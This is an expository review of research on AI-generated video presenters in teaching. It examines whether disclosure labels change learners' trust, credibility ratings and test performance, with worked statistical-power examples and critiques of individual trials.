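# Does telling learners that a presenter is AI-generated change their trust and their learning?

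## Synthetic presenters, disclosure, and what trust and learning mean

A synthetic presenter is a face, a voice or both, generated by artificial intelligence (AI), that delivers a lesson or a message. It may copy a real person or be invented. Universities use synthetic presenters in recorded lectures, companies in staff training, health agencies in public advice and advertisers in commercials, largely because a producer can make a new video from a revised script without booking a studio or a speaker. Viewers often mistake the result for a recording of a real person, so a growing number of laws require a disclosure label, meaning any notice that the presenter or the content is AI-generated.

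Experiments on the effects of AI labels come from several fields that rarely use the same terms. Some compare a human lecturer with an avatar, while others show everyone the same material and change only the caption. Few have varied the label on a synthetic instructor and also tested what students learned, so an answer about lessons must rely partly on studies of news headlines, health messages and written work.

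### How a synthetic presenter is made

*Talking Slide Avatars* (Wu, 2026) describes how one instructor can make a video of a talking portrait in a web browser with free software. The instructor writes a short script, and a text-to-speech program, OpenVoice, reads it aloud in a stock voice. If the instructor wants a particular voice, OpenVoice extracts a numerical summary of how a speaker sounds from a sample recording and shifts the stock audio towards it. Another program, Ditto-TalkingHead, turns the audio and a single still portrait into a video in which the portrait speaks. The instructor then adds the clip to a slide. Wu advises keeping it to between 10 and 30 seconds, partly because flaws in the animation show more in longer clips.

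Animating the face usually takes two steps, according to the survey of earlier systems in *OmniTalker* (2025). One model converts the sound into a description of motion, such as the changing positions of points on the face, and another draws video frames in which the pictured face follows that motion. OmniTalker itself generates head pose and expression directly from the text.

A synthetic presenter's script, voice and face come from separate steps, so the finished clip doesn't show who wrote the words. The teacher may have written every line, edited a chatbot's draft, or used one without reading it. The label "AI-generated" fits all of these cases, so viewers guess which one applies. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), earlier research on news headlines found that people who saw an AI label assumed that AI had written the whole text.

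Three kinds of presenter are common in teaching. One is a clone of the real teacher. Rosa-García (2024), in *Student Reactions to AI-Replicant Professor in an Econ101 Teaching Video*, used ChatGPT-4 to write the script and the avatar company HeyGen to make a replica of the students' own professor. Jo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Lecture*, put a clone inside an existing lecture video, where it answers students' questions. GPT-5 supplies the words, ElevenLabs the voice and HeyGen the face. A clone has the authority of a real person who may never have said what it says, which worried the instructors whom Jo and colleagues interviewed.

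Another kind is the invented avatar, which resembles no one the students know. Vallis, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Student Perceptions of AI-Generated Avatars in Teaching Business Ethics*, licensed a stock avatar from a commercial platform for a postgraduate course at the University of Sydney. They called it "AI presenter" because a personal name might have suggested that it had a mind. Arkün-Kocadere and Çağlar-Özhan (2024), in *Video Lectures With AI-Generated Instructors*, made theirs with Vidext, which needs only a script and a choice of avatar.

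The simplest kind of synthetic presenter is an artificial voice over slides or graphics, with no face. An experiment presented at a 2025 conference of Media & Learning (2025) put this in a separate group from the avatar, which makes sense because viewers have far fewer clues that a voice is artificial, and there is no face to look uncanny. Other presentations mix real and synthetic elements. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (Gazis, Chamalidou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 37 studies on large online courses and related teaching, describes software that dubs a real lecture into another language in the lecturer's own vocal character, although the lecturer never spoke the dubbed words.

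### How viewers find out

Disclosure can come before, during or after a video. In the Sydney course, the subject coordinator recorded an introduction, shown before the videos, explaining that an avatar would present the topic. Each video carried the on-screen label "AI presenter", and the avatar also said, "this content has been delivered by me, an AI-generated avatar".

Software can detect machine-readable marks, but viewers don't perceive them. A producer can write a video's origin into the file's metadata or hide a faint pattern in the picture or sound. These marks inform viewers only if the platform or player reads them and displays a notice.

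Late discovery means learning only after viewing that the presenter or content was AI-generated. It can happen by accident, when a classmate tells a student, or by design, when a researcher reveals it at the end of an experiment. Gazis and colleagues found that researchers had clearly disclosed the avatar in only a minority of the studies reviewed, and in most studies they told participants afterwards. A summary of research from the University of Arizona suggests that people lose more trust when someone else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves.

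The wording of a label also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on social media, separates labels about process ("made with AI") from labels about harm ("may mislead"), but viewers do not always keep the two apart. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* notes that people read "deepfake" or "manipulated" as a sign of intent to deceive, while they took "AI generated" to describe only how an item was made. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that the amount of detail in a notice also changed its effect on news readers. Results for one label therefore depend partly on its wording, size and timing.

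Labelling some content can also lead people to infer that unlabelled content must be human-made or true. This inference is called implied authenticity.

### What the experiments measure

"Trust" in this literature covers at least message credibility, which is how accurate, authentic and believable viewers judge the content to be, and source trust, which is how far they trust the person or institution behind it. Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, use a definition common across the social sciences, in which trust is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to what another party does. A student who accepts a lecturer's account without checking it trusts in this sense, but rating a video 5 out of 7 for accuracy does not by itself show such trust.

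Social presence is the feeling that a real person is there and attending to you. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. A live video call produces more of it than a page of text.

Learning also divides into retention, which is remembering what the lesson taught, and transfer, which is applying it to a new problem. Lindhaus, Bolin and colleagues (2024) tested both in *Toward the role of social agency in explaining the personalization effect*. After reading a text about the human eye, students judged 13 statements true or false, reworded so that remembering the phrasing would not be enough, and then solved six new problems that required them to use what they had read. Persuasion is a change in what someone believes, supports or does, in the direction the message argues for.

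A loss of trust does not imply a loss of learning, or vice versa, because these outcomes depend on different things. A retention test measures memory of the lesson, so a student who thinks the avatar is probably wrong can still get full marks by recalling what it said. Transfer requires working through the material, which takes effort that retention may not need. One trial, *The interaction effect of pedagogical agent and emotional feedback on effective learning*, found that an on-screen agent lowered transfer but not retention. A less credible source can still persuade people if its arguments are good enough. That would explain why *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered rated accuracy without significantly lowering support for the policy described. Arkün-Kocadere and Çağlar-Özhan likewise found that engagement dropped with an avatar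 but test scores did not.

### The presenter effect and the label effect

The presenter effect is the difference in outcome between a human presenter and a synthetic one. The label effect is the difference in outcome between the same content with and without a disclosure label. The table illustrates how the two effects can differ, using invented average credibility ratings, from 1 to 7, for four groups who hear the same script.

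| Invented ratings | No AI label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human presenter | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Synthetic presenter | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The presenter effect is a drop of 0.4 down either column, and the label effect is a drop of 0.6 across either row. If a researcher compared an ordinary human lecture with an openly labelled avatar, which is how the choice would look to a university, the drop would be 1.0. Those two groups alone wouldn't show how much of the drop came from the avatar's voice and face and how much from the label. If most of it came from the label, better animation would hardly help.

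The top right cell is odd because researchers must tell people that a human being is AI-generated and correct this afterwards. It is still useful because it shows the label's effect when there is nothing synthetic to notice. Many label studies use only human-made material. As *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out, a design that holds the true source constant can estimate the effect of the label but not the effect of the source.

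Some viewers will recognise an unlabelled avatar as AI-generated, so the left-hand column is a reliable no-label comparison only if the experimenter asks people what they thought they were watching. The label effect may also differ between the rows. A label might lower the rating of a human lecturer by 0.9, because people would otherwise have believed the lecturer was real, but lower the rating of an avatar that everyone had already recognised by only 0.1. The bottom row is the relevant one for a rule about labelling synthetic presenters, because it shows the label's effect on avatars.

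### Informed trust and discernment

A fall in trust is harmful if the lesson is right but useful if it is wrong. The better goal is informed trust, where learners know what the source is and trust it according to how reliable it is. Researchers can check whether learners know the source by asking them who or what presented the video. To check whether trust matches reliability, they need to measure discernment, the gap between belief in true content and belief in false content.

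In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two avatar lessons explain why the Earth has seasons. In one, the avatar correctly says the cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis, and in the other it makes the common mistake of saying the cause is the Earth's changing distance from the Sun. Separate groups watch each lesson under one of three labelling conditions and rate their belief in its explanation from 0 to 100.

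| Invented belief scores | Right lesson | Wrong lesson | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| "AI-generated" | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| "AI-generated. Check the main claim in your textbook." | 67 | 33 | 34 |

The plain label lowers belief in both lessons by 10 points, so viewers become more doubtful but no better at telling right from wrong. The label with the advice lowers belief in the right lesson by 3 points and in the wrong one by 17, because some viewers check the textbook. Average belief across the two lessons falls from 60 to 50 with either label, so a study that reported only the average would show no difference between them. A study that used only an accurate lesson would show that both labels did harm, and would miss the drop in belief in the wrong lesson.

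A learner can also have discernment or knowledge of the source without the other. An astronomer would reject the incorrect lesson without knowing or caring what the presenter was, and a beginner may know the presenter is an avatar and still believe the lesson.

### Four predictions about labels

The most familiar prediction is that a label lowers credibility. One reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency in many decisions to trust an algorithm's output less than a human's. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* offers this as a compelling explanation for its result. Schilke and Reimann focus instead on trust in the person who uses AI. They argue that disclosure raises doubts about legitimacy, the sense that someone is acting properly for their role. In their example, a personnel manager admits to shortlisting candidates with ChatGPT. Colleagues may see the practice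 as untypical of the job, then as a sign of weak commitment, then as inauthentic, with each doubt leading to the next until trust falls. In a classroom, algorithm aversion could make students doubt the lesson, while legitimacy doubts could reduce their trust in the teacher even when the lesson is accurate and they believe it.

A label might instead reduce effort, a prediction that comes from the work of the psychologist Richard Mayer. In *What Works with Designing Effective Multimedia Instruction*, Mayer (2025) divides a learner's limited mental capacity among processing wasted on bad design, processing needed to take in the material, and "generative" processing, which makes sense of it. Only motivated learners do generative processing. Social agency theory holds that social cues supply some of that motivation. In Mayer and Fiorella's account, a conversational style or a human voice creates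 a sense of partnership with the instructor, so learners try harder, as people do when someone is talking to them. If a label breaks that sense of partnership, learners should stop making the extra effort, and transfer should suffer more than retention.

The least certain step is whether partnership depends on the cues themselves or on what the learner believes about them. A label doesn't change the smile, the gaze or the friendly "you". *The Cognitive-Affective-Social Theory of Learning in digital Environments (CASTLE)* draws on a tradition in which people respond socially to computers even without meaning to, and if that is right, a label should make little difference to effort. The next step is also in doubt. Lindhaus and colleagues rewrote a text to address readers directly, which raised ratings of its conversational character but not task involvement or test scores. Some researchers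 think social cues hinder learning rather than help it. *The Impact of Emotional Feedback and Elaborated Feedback of a Pedagogical Agent* contrasts social agency theory with an interference theory, in which an on-screen character competes with the material for attention. On that theory, losing interest in the character would not harm learning.

Theories of persuasion suggest that a label could also help, by making viewers examine a lesson more closely. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model, from 1994, holds that people learn how advertisers and other persuaders work, and that recognising a tactic changes how they respond to it. A label could prompt that recognition. In Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, people weigh the content of a message when they have the motivation and the ability, and otherwise use a shortcut, such as trusting experts. Weighing the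 content should raise discernment, because viewers should find more faults in unsound lessons than in sound ones. A shortcut such as "machines make things up" should lower belief in both by similar amounts, as the plain label did in the invented example. The difficulty in education is that beginners have little ability to judge the content, because they do not know the subject and have little to check a lesson against unless someone supplies a textbook or a second source.

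Finally, a label may do nothing because viewers don't notice it. Some of the Sydney students missed the introduction, the on-screen label and the avatar's own statement, and were "really shocked" when their teachers told them. In the data, an unnoticed label looks the same as one that viewers read and disregarded, so an experimenter can separate the two only by asking viewers afterwards whether they saw it. A larger label might fix the first problem but would do nothing for the second. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant effect of authorship labels on persuasion among 1,601 Americans, which raises the question of whether participants noticed the labels.

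### Effect size and the number of people a trial needs

Researchers compare effects across tests with different scales by using the effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Mayer's example is a lesson whose basic version yields an average of 10 on a transfer test and whose improved version yields 12, with a standard deviation of 5:

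d = (12 − 10) / 5 = 0.40

If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the improved group then does better than about 66% of the basic group. At d = 0.2 the figure is 58%, a difference that is hard to notice in a classroom but still worth having across thousands of students.

A small effect needs a large trial. The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and the customary target is 80%. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between two groups of n people varies by chance from one trial to the next by about √(2/n). Under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 times that amount. For this to happen in 80% of trials, the true effect must be about 2.8 times that amount. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7/d², hence the rule of thumb:

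people per group ≈ 16 / d²

If each person sees only one version, detecting an effect size of 0.5 takes 64 people in each group, and detecting one of 0.2 takes 400. Trials in which everyone sees both versions need fewer people, but watching a lesson with and without a label reveals the study's purpose to participants.

A trial needs more people when some learners don't notice the label. If a label has an effect of 0.4 on those who notice it, and only half do, the average effect is 0.2 and the trial needs 400 people per group instead of 100. Measuring discernment takes a larger sample still, because it means comparing the label's effect on right lessons with its effect on wrong ones. With separate groups for the right and wrong lessons, detecting a gap of 0.5 between the two effects takes about 128 people in each of four groups, or 512 in total, compared with 128 in total to detect an effect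 of 0.5 between two groups.

Published studies often have fewer participants than this rule requires. Lindhaus and colleagues expected an effect of 0.42 and calculated that 63 people across three groups would be enough. The rule requires about 91 people in each of two groups for an effect that size. Their first experiment compared 21 students with 45, which gave it roughly one chance in three of detecting the effect they expected, so its finding of no gain in learning is weak evidence that there was none. A class of 100 split in half can reliably detect only effects of about 0.57 or larger, so a finding of "no significant difference" is compatible with a loss of 0.3, which a teacher would want to know about.

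## Trials that compare human and AI presenters

When researchers replace a filmed teacher with a synthetic one, learners usually score about the same on a test but like the lesson somewhat less. The evidence comes mostly from small trials, and several of them changed the script along with the presenter. Many researchers also don't report what they told participants about AI. This matters because participants who know that a study concerns AI have been partly told that the presenter is AI-generated, even if no caption appears on the screen.

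### Same script, different presenter

Leiker, Gyllen and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI for learning*, took a 4.5-minute introduction to energy sources from the training courses of EIT InnoEnergy, a European sustainable-energy company, and made a second version with the same content on the avatar platform Synthesia. The avatar was close to the instructor in age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned 52 adult learners to the avatar and 31 to the instructor. Average scores on a short test rose by 1.00 points with the avatar and 0.94 with the instructor, and the two groups rated the course similarly.

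Leiker and colleagues did not tell participants which version they had, and some people who watched the avatar never noticed that it was AI-generated. At least one of them was expecting AI and still missed it, judging by the comment "I do not see where the AI Content generated comes in?"

Mutlu Cukurova, one of Leiker's co-authors, then worked on a larger trial, *Adult learners' recall and recognition performance and affective feedback* (Li, Barry and Cukurova, 2024). The researchers recruited 500 people online, 100 for a pilot and 400 for the main experiment. Everyone studied a workplace training lesson on food hygiene. One group watched a video of a human instructor, and another watched a Synthesia avatar speaking the same words. Two more groups read the words as text, which the researchers credited to a person for one group and to AI for the other. Everyone took a 30-minute break before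 the test.

On yes-or-no questions, which test recognition, the avatar group averaged 63.1 out of 100 and the human-video group averaged 60.1. On fill-in-the-blank questions, which test recall, the avatar group averaged 52.3 and the human-video group averaged 56.5. Differences among the four groups were not statistically significant on either test. The gaps were larger on some individual questions. The human-video group did much better on one (d = 0.85), and the avatar group did better on another (d = 0.47). The avatar also spoke faster, finishing in 6 minutes 19 seconds compared with the instructor's 7 minutes 31 seconds, so the videos differed in pace as well as presenter.

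Li and colleagues do not report telling viewers that the avatar was AI-generated. Many could tell anyway. They report that 24% of the avatar group found the avatar distracting or uncomfortable, and one person "couldn't get past the fakeness". Yet the two video groups gave similar ratings on 16 adjectives, including "friendly", "honest" and "sly", and 94% of each group said they would be glad to learn from such videos at work. Synthesia's engineers helped design and refine the avatar video, so it may have been better than one made by a trainer working alone.

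Students disliked the avatar much more in the Turkish trial by Arkün-Kocadere and Çağlar-Özhan. Undergraduates watched two ten-minute lessons on gamification over two weeks, 48 of them with an avatar and 52 with a human lecturer they did not know. The script and slides were the same. On an engagement questionnaire scored from 15 to 105, the human lecturer's group averaged 59.5 and the avatar's group 46.8, about 0.78 standard deviations lower. The gap was widest for empathy, meaning sharing the teacher's feelings. Both groups averaged about 5.5 on a ten-question test before the lessons. Afterwards, the human lecturer's group averaged 7.35 and the avatar's group 7.29.

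Arkün-Kocadere and Çağlar-Özhan do not report what they told the avatar group. They showed both versions to a separate focus group of eight students. One compared the avatar's voice to a car's navigation system. Another blamed the moving figure and thought the synthetic voice alone "might not have felt so different from the human version". A third suspected that seeing the two side by side had made the avatar seem more artificial. If so, trials that show everyone both presenters will exaggerate the preference for humans, because students on a real course normally see only one.

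### When AI writes the script too

A teacher who uses an avatar to save time may well let AI write the lesson too. *Comparing human-made and AI-generated teaching videos*, by Netland, von Dzengelevski and colleagues, tested that case with four videos on operations management, each about three minutes long. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the scripts, image generators supplied the illustrations, and the program now called HeyGen made a clone of each teacher from one photograph. An AI video took three or four hours to make, and a human-made one took 16 to 28 hours.

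The 447 participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each watched all four videos, alternating between two human-made and two AI-made ones, and rated each video before taking a 12-question exam. Human videos averaged 4.17 out of 5 for learning experience and AI videos 4.03. After adjustment for topic and background, the gap was 0.16 points, or about 0.23 standard deviations. The exam had three questions per topic, and participants averaged 1.24 correct answers on topics with a human video and 1.23 on topics with an AI video.

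Netland and colleagues published their instructions. Before the first video, everyone read that AI had helped to make some of the four videos, but not which ones. This partial disclosure gave viewers a reason to look for signs of AI in all four. The lower ratings for AI videos may therefore be partly due to the notice's effect on viewers who correctly guessed which videos used AI.

The exam result is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. The exam had three questions with four options each, so guessing would give an average of 0.75 correct answers, and participants averaged only about half a question more. No pretest measured what they already knew. Participants who said they were familiar with the topics scored slightly lower, which may be a sign that some answered carelessly. If few people learned much from any of the videos, a real difference between presenters would have been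 hard to detect.

Netland and colleagues also report that viewers preferred the AI version on two topics and the human version on the other two. This may reflect differences between the groups rather than the topics. Because the videos alternated between AI and human presenters, the same group saw the preferred version of all four topics, which means that group gave higher ratings throughout. The researchers had recruited the two groups two weeks apart. The overall preference for human videos is better supported, since every participant rated both kinds.

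In *From recorded to AI-generated instructional videos*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 76 students in western China to a recorded or an AI-generated lesson on eight difficult English words. For the AI-generated lesson, a version of GPT-4 wrote the script from the slides, and other programs produced a synthetic voice and animated an image of the teacher from the recorded lesson. Two experts checked the script. The AI group remembered more word meanings, averaging 7.50 out of 8 against 6.53. It also scored higher on the transfer test, which asked students to use the words in sentences and to pick synonyms and antonyms, but that difference (18.11 against 16.87 out of 24) was not significant.

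Students felt less social presence with the AI teacher than with the human teacher (2.89 against 3.66 on a five-point scale). Their trust was also lower (4.16 against 4.76 on a seven-point scale), though the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). A trial with 38 people in each group has only about an even chance of detecting a gap that size, so this is poor evidence that trust was unaffected.

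Xu and colleagues suggest that the synthetic voice's standard pronunciation and the tidier script helped students remember the words. Either could have helped, but their effects can't be separated because the script, voice and face all changed together. A clear, consistent voice is also unusually helpful in a vocabulary lesson, and the same advantage may not appear in a lesson that works through a long argument. The paper does not report what students knew about the use of AI.

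### A synthetic voice over slides

*Transforming Higher Education with AI-Powered Video Lectures* (Zhang, 2025) compares AI and human narration in video lectures that didn't show a presenter's face. For two weeks, students on two computing courses in Australia watched slides with a script by Google's Gemini and a voice from Amazon Polly, a text-to-speech service. Zhang compared their quiz marks with those of the previous semester's students, who had seen the same slides with a human narrator. Students in the AI semester scored higher on two of the four quizzes and lower on the other two, but none of the differences was significant.

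This was not a randomised trial. One course shrank from 67 students to 37 between semesters and the other grew from 35 to 134, so the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the voice. Zhang does not say whether students were told the voice was AI-generated, but at least one knew, and complained about "the AI-generated voice in place of a human".

### How large a loss could these trials have missed?

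Five of these trials randomly assigned a human or synthetic presenter, or alternated the two, and reported enough detail to put the results on one scale. The table gives the learning difference in standard deviations, with a plus sign where the AI group did better. The last column gives the smallest true difference that each trial could detect with the usual 80% power.

| Trial | What the test measured | AI minus human | Smallest detectable difference |
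|---|---|---|---|
| Leiker and colleagues | Gain on a short test | +0.06 | 0.64 |
| Li and colleagues | Recognition | +0.20 | 0.41 |
| Li and colleagues | Recall | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| Arkün-Kocadere and Çağlar-Özhan | Ten-question test | −0.03 | 0.56 |
| Xu and colleagues | Retention | +0.63 | 0.64 |
| Xu and colleagues | Transfer | +0.31 | 0.64 |
| Netland and colleagues | Exam | −0.01 | 0.13 |

Some differences favor human presenters and others favor AI presenters, which is some reassurance that synthetic presenters do not cause a large loss of learning. A loss of 0.2 could have gone undetected in every trial except Netland's. That trial had the most participants, but they did only modestly better than guessing on its exam.

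Albrecht (2026) presents *Learning Gain and User Experience of AI Avatar–Based and Human-Presented Explainer Videos* as a test of feasibility with 13 engineering students. Seven saw an avatar first and six saw a human first. Groups that small can reliably reveal only differences of about 1.6 standard deviations or more, and Albrecht warns against treating the similar scores as proof that the formats are equivalent.

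### Credibility and suspicion

Labels are most likely to affect credibility, but none of the trials above measured it with a standard scale. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) used one in three experiments with Americans recruited online. All three used a video of an actor giving a lesson on viruses, including measles and Zika. The researchers left out a section on COVID-19 because many viewers would already have strong opinions about it. Each viewer's message credibility score was the average of three ratings they gave the video, each from 1 to 7.

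The first two experiments used no synthetic media. In Study I, 333 people watched the first two minutes of the lesson, either normally or with a faint duplicate of the picture drifting over it. Credibility was 6.2 for the normal video and 5.8 for the distorted one. In Study II, 355 people watched the full 447-second lesson either normally, with a ghosted picture, with an echo on the voice, or with the sound running a second late. None of the distortions significantly lowered credibility, and learning did not change. The drop in Study I still matters for avatar research, because a synthetic presenter with visible flaws may lose credibility simply for looking badly made.

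In Study III, Wegmann and colleagues varied the face and the voice separately. They made a synthetic face by animating a portrait to follow the actor's movements, and a synthetic voice with a model trained on 14 minutes of recorded speech. The 365 participants saw the real video, the synthetic face with the real voice, the real face with the synthetic voice, or the synthetic face with the synthetic voice. The paper does not mention telling participants about AI before they watched.

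When both face and voice were synthetic, credibility fell from 6.18 to 5.64, or about half a standard deviation, though viewers still found the lesson fairly credible. Neither change alone lowered credibility significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Wegmann and colleagues say in their summary that the visual flaws lowered credibility more than the synthetic voice, but their appendix suggests the opposite. There, the drop from the voice alone is about 0.46, nearly as large as the drop from both together, and the evidence of a drop from the face alone is weaker. The synthetic face made the presenter seem less vivid.

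The researchers had expected the flaws to make the video harder to process and therefore less believable, since people tend to trust what they take in easily. Viewers found the synthetic versions just as easy to watch, so something else must explain the loss of credibility.

Participants answered 16 multiple-choice questions, half on facts and half on concepts, before and after the lesson. Their gains did not differ significantly among the four versions. Wegmann and colleagues note that the soundtrack carried all the information the test required. A strange face could distract learners from that information but not remove it. The result might be different for a lesson that depends on watching someone demonstrate a technique.

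Afterwards, the researchers asked, "Do you think the video has been digitally altered?"

| Version shown in Study III | Yes | Don't know | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real face and voice | 14% | 39% | 47% |
| Synthetic voice only | 32% | 38% | 30% |
| Synthetic face only | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Synthetic face and voice | 54% | 28% | 18% |

Nearly half of those who saw the fully synthetic version did not identify it as altered, and more than half of those who saw the real one suspected it was altered or were unsure. Answers about the real videos in Studies I and II were similar, with 10% to 14% of viewers saying "yes" and roughly 40% unsure. Many viewers therefore doubted real videos even without a label.

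These figures probably overstate how many people would become suspicious on their own, because the question raises the possibility. "Digitally altered" is also broader than "AI-generated". The 14% who said "yes" to the real video were technically right, because the actor had stood in front of a green screen, which the researchers replaced with a grey background.

People who suspected that the video had been altered rated it as less credible, with a correlation of −0.40 in Study III. This correlation does not measure the effect of telling someone that a video is AI-generated. The calculation pools all four versions, and some of the correlation arises because viewers were more suspicious of the synthetic versions and also rated them lower. One of the three credibility ratings was for authenticity, which anyone who thinks a video is altered will naturally rate lower. Viewers who found the lesson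 unconvincing may also have begun to suspect the video for that reason.

### What these designs cannot show

None of these trials measured the effect of labeling a synthetic video, because none showed the same synthetic presenter with and without a label. The Wegmann results suggest that a label would have less effect on the 54% of viewers who already suspected the fully synthetic video than on the other 46%, many of whom would learn something new from it. A trial without labels averages the scores of both groups, so equal test scores there do not guarantee equal scores when every viewer knows the presenter is synthetic.

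Long-term retention is also largely untested. Li and colleagues waited 30 minutes before testing people, and most of the other trials tested them in the same session as the lesson. The Turkish students may have had about a week between the first of their two lessons and the test, but nobody checked what they remembered a month later.

The effect of a whole course is even harder to infer from lessons of three to ten minutes, especially as participants had little choice but to watch. The Turkish students sat in a computer laboratory, and Wegmann and colleagues disabled the playback controls. On a real course, students who find an avatar dull can skip the video, so the lower engagement that did not reduce learning in the laboratory could do so there. Zhang's two weeks of real teaching come closest to testing this, but without random assignment. Gazis and colleagues describe an online course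 with 133 students in which a humanoid agent on the slides was associated with better quiz results and higher satisfaction. That finding concerns the value of having an agent and is weak evidence about replacing a filmed lecturer.

Most of these trials used old technology. Netland and colleagues made their AI videos in spring 2023, and Wegmann and colleagues collected the data for Study III that September, using a synthetic face only 256 pixels wide. Among the later trials, Zhang's used a newer script generator but no face, and Albrecht's students saw a Synthesia avatar in June 2024. Albrecht also summarises a January 2026 review of 15 studies published between 2023 and 2025. The review also found broadly equal short-term learning, with differences in how viewers perceived the videos.

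Better avatars should narrow the part of the gap that comes from flat voices and odd movements. They will also be harder to spot, so more viewers than in 2023 will learn from the label that the presenter is AI-generated.

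## Trials that change only what learners are told about a lesson

People who are told that AI made a lesson usually rate it a little lower than people who see the same lesson without being told. Whether they also learn less is less clear, because most researchers asked for opinions and did not test learning. The largest trial with a test found a small loss in learning, but it used health posts from social media. None of the trials labelled a synthetic instructor as AI-generated and then tested retention or transfer, and there may be no published trial that does.

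### A cloned professor in Murcia

Rosa-García's trial came closest to an ordinary class. In October 2023, 97 first-year economics and business students at the University of Murcia in Spain watched a clone of their own professor explain elasticity of demand, which is how much the quantity people buy changes when the price changes. They had volunteered at the start of a class to assess new teaching materials.

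The students first read a paragraph on the same topic and rated how useful such material would be for their learning, from 1 ("not at all useful") to 7 ("extremely useful"). Nobody told them that ChatGPT-4 had written it. They then watched the video and rated it on the same scale. The forms for the video differed only in one sentence about the series that might follow. On 48 forms, the series would feature "an artificial intelligence-generated model that mimics the image and voice" of the teacher, and on the other 49 it would feature the teacher.

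The form given to the 49 "uninformed" students implied that a real person was presenting, so the gap between the groups may be larger than the gap between a labelled video and an unlabelled one. The question was also about a future series, not the video shown. A student could find the clip clear and still dislike the idea of a term of lessons taught by avatars, particularly since, as Rosa-García points out, many students choose a campus university for the contact with teachers. Expected usefulness is related to message credibility and source trust but differs from both.

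Uninformed students rated the video 6.14 on average, and informed students rated it 5.65. The difference is about 0.40 standard deviations and barely significant (p = 0.047), and the data are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from almost zero to almost one point. By the rule of 16/d², groups of 48 and 49 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.57 standard deviations or more, and this trial had roughly an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.40. Small trials that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant.

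Rosa-García also subtracted each student's text rating from their video rating. The video was rated 0.35 points higher than the text among uninformed students and 0.02 points higher among informed ones, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.354). This mostly reflects a weaker test rather than a failure to confirm the main result. Subtracting an earlier rating makes a comparison more precise only when people who rate one item highly also tend to rate the other highly. The standard deviations in the paper imply that the two ratings were almost unrelated, so the subtraction mainly added noise.

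The label seemed to matter more to the 53 economics students than to the 44 business students. The difference in ratings was 0.65 points among the economics students and 0.34 points, which was not significant, among the business students. The economics students watched on a classroom screen, but the projection failed in the business students' session, so they watched on their phones. With 21 to 27 students in each subgroup, the trial can't show whether the phones, the subject or chance explains why the results differed.

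The written comments suggest how the label worked. Ten informed students rated the video at least two points below the text. Nine of them commented, and seven named specific faults such as its "artificial appearance". Only four uninformed students rated the video that far below the text, and neither of the two who commented mentioned a disadvantage. Everyone had seen the same video, so the label either made students look for faults or gave them a reason to mention faults they had already seen. The faults that Rosa-García reports concern the presentation, not the economics.

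### Labels on other synthetic faces and voices

*The Influence of Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers on Video Viewer Experience* showed 107 people videos of humanlike characters, with or without a disclaimer that AI had been used to generate or manipulate the video. The researchers expected the disclaimer to make the experience worse, but the data did not support this. If half the viewers saw the disclaimer, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.55 standard deviations or more. It could easily have missed a drop as large as Murcia's, especially if many viewers had already recognised the characters as synthetic.

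*Voices of Authority?!* (Hebbel-Seeger, 2026) tested an audio-only podcast episode about AI-generated video in universities. The five-and-a-half-minute episode was made with Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into a conversation between two synthetic hosts. Sixty people listened, and only one of the two groups knew that the episode was AI-generated. According to the text of the paper, the informed listeners trusted the hosts more and felt less need to check the facts. Only the fact-checking result was significant (p = 0.038), and it would not remain significant after correction for the four comparisons.

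The direction of these results is uncertain. According to a note under the results, the scale ran from 1 for "fully agree" to 5 for "fully disagree". If the note is right, informed listeners felt a greater need to fact-check than the others (averaging 2.00 against 2.57) and trusted the hosts less (3.11 against 2.68). The label would then have made them warier, as most disclosure research would predict. If the text is right, the label made people less careful, which would be an odd and worrying result. The trial can't count as evidence for either effect until someone establishes which way the scale ran.

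The listeners were also unusual. Student assistants recruited them from their own networks, and 52 of the 60 rated their familiarity with generative AI as high or very high. The episode's subject would have made both groups think about AI-generated media, whatever the researcher told them.

### Labels on explanatory texts

Written explanations are less like a lecture, but researchers can test them on far more people. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (2026), König, Podszun and colleagues asked 774 German adults to read a short answer to a common question about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written the answers and a nutritional scientist had checked them. Half of the readers saw a line under the text that read, "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

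Readers who got the note rated the text 5.21 out of 7 for trustworthiness, and the others rated it 5.38. The difference was small (d = 0.14) and not quite significant, and the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of d = 0.28. König and colleagues had left out 54 people who said that their answers should not be used. Including them made the drop significant (p = 0.030) but hardly changed its size. Readers in the two groups were almost equally sure that they had understood the text (d = 0.04), but people can misjudge their own understanding, and the study did not test their knowledge with this question.

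Most readers missed the note or forgot it. Of the 383 who got it, 159 said that the text had named its source, and 135 of these (35% of the 383) correctly gave ChatGPT or AI. If the note influenced only those 135, an average effect of 0.14 would imply an effect of about 0.40 among them. That is a guess, since someone can react to a note and then forget it. Trust did not differ significantly between readers who recalled a source and those who did not, but the comparison was not fair because those who recalled AI had more years of education and knew more about nutrition.

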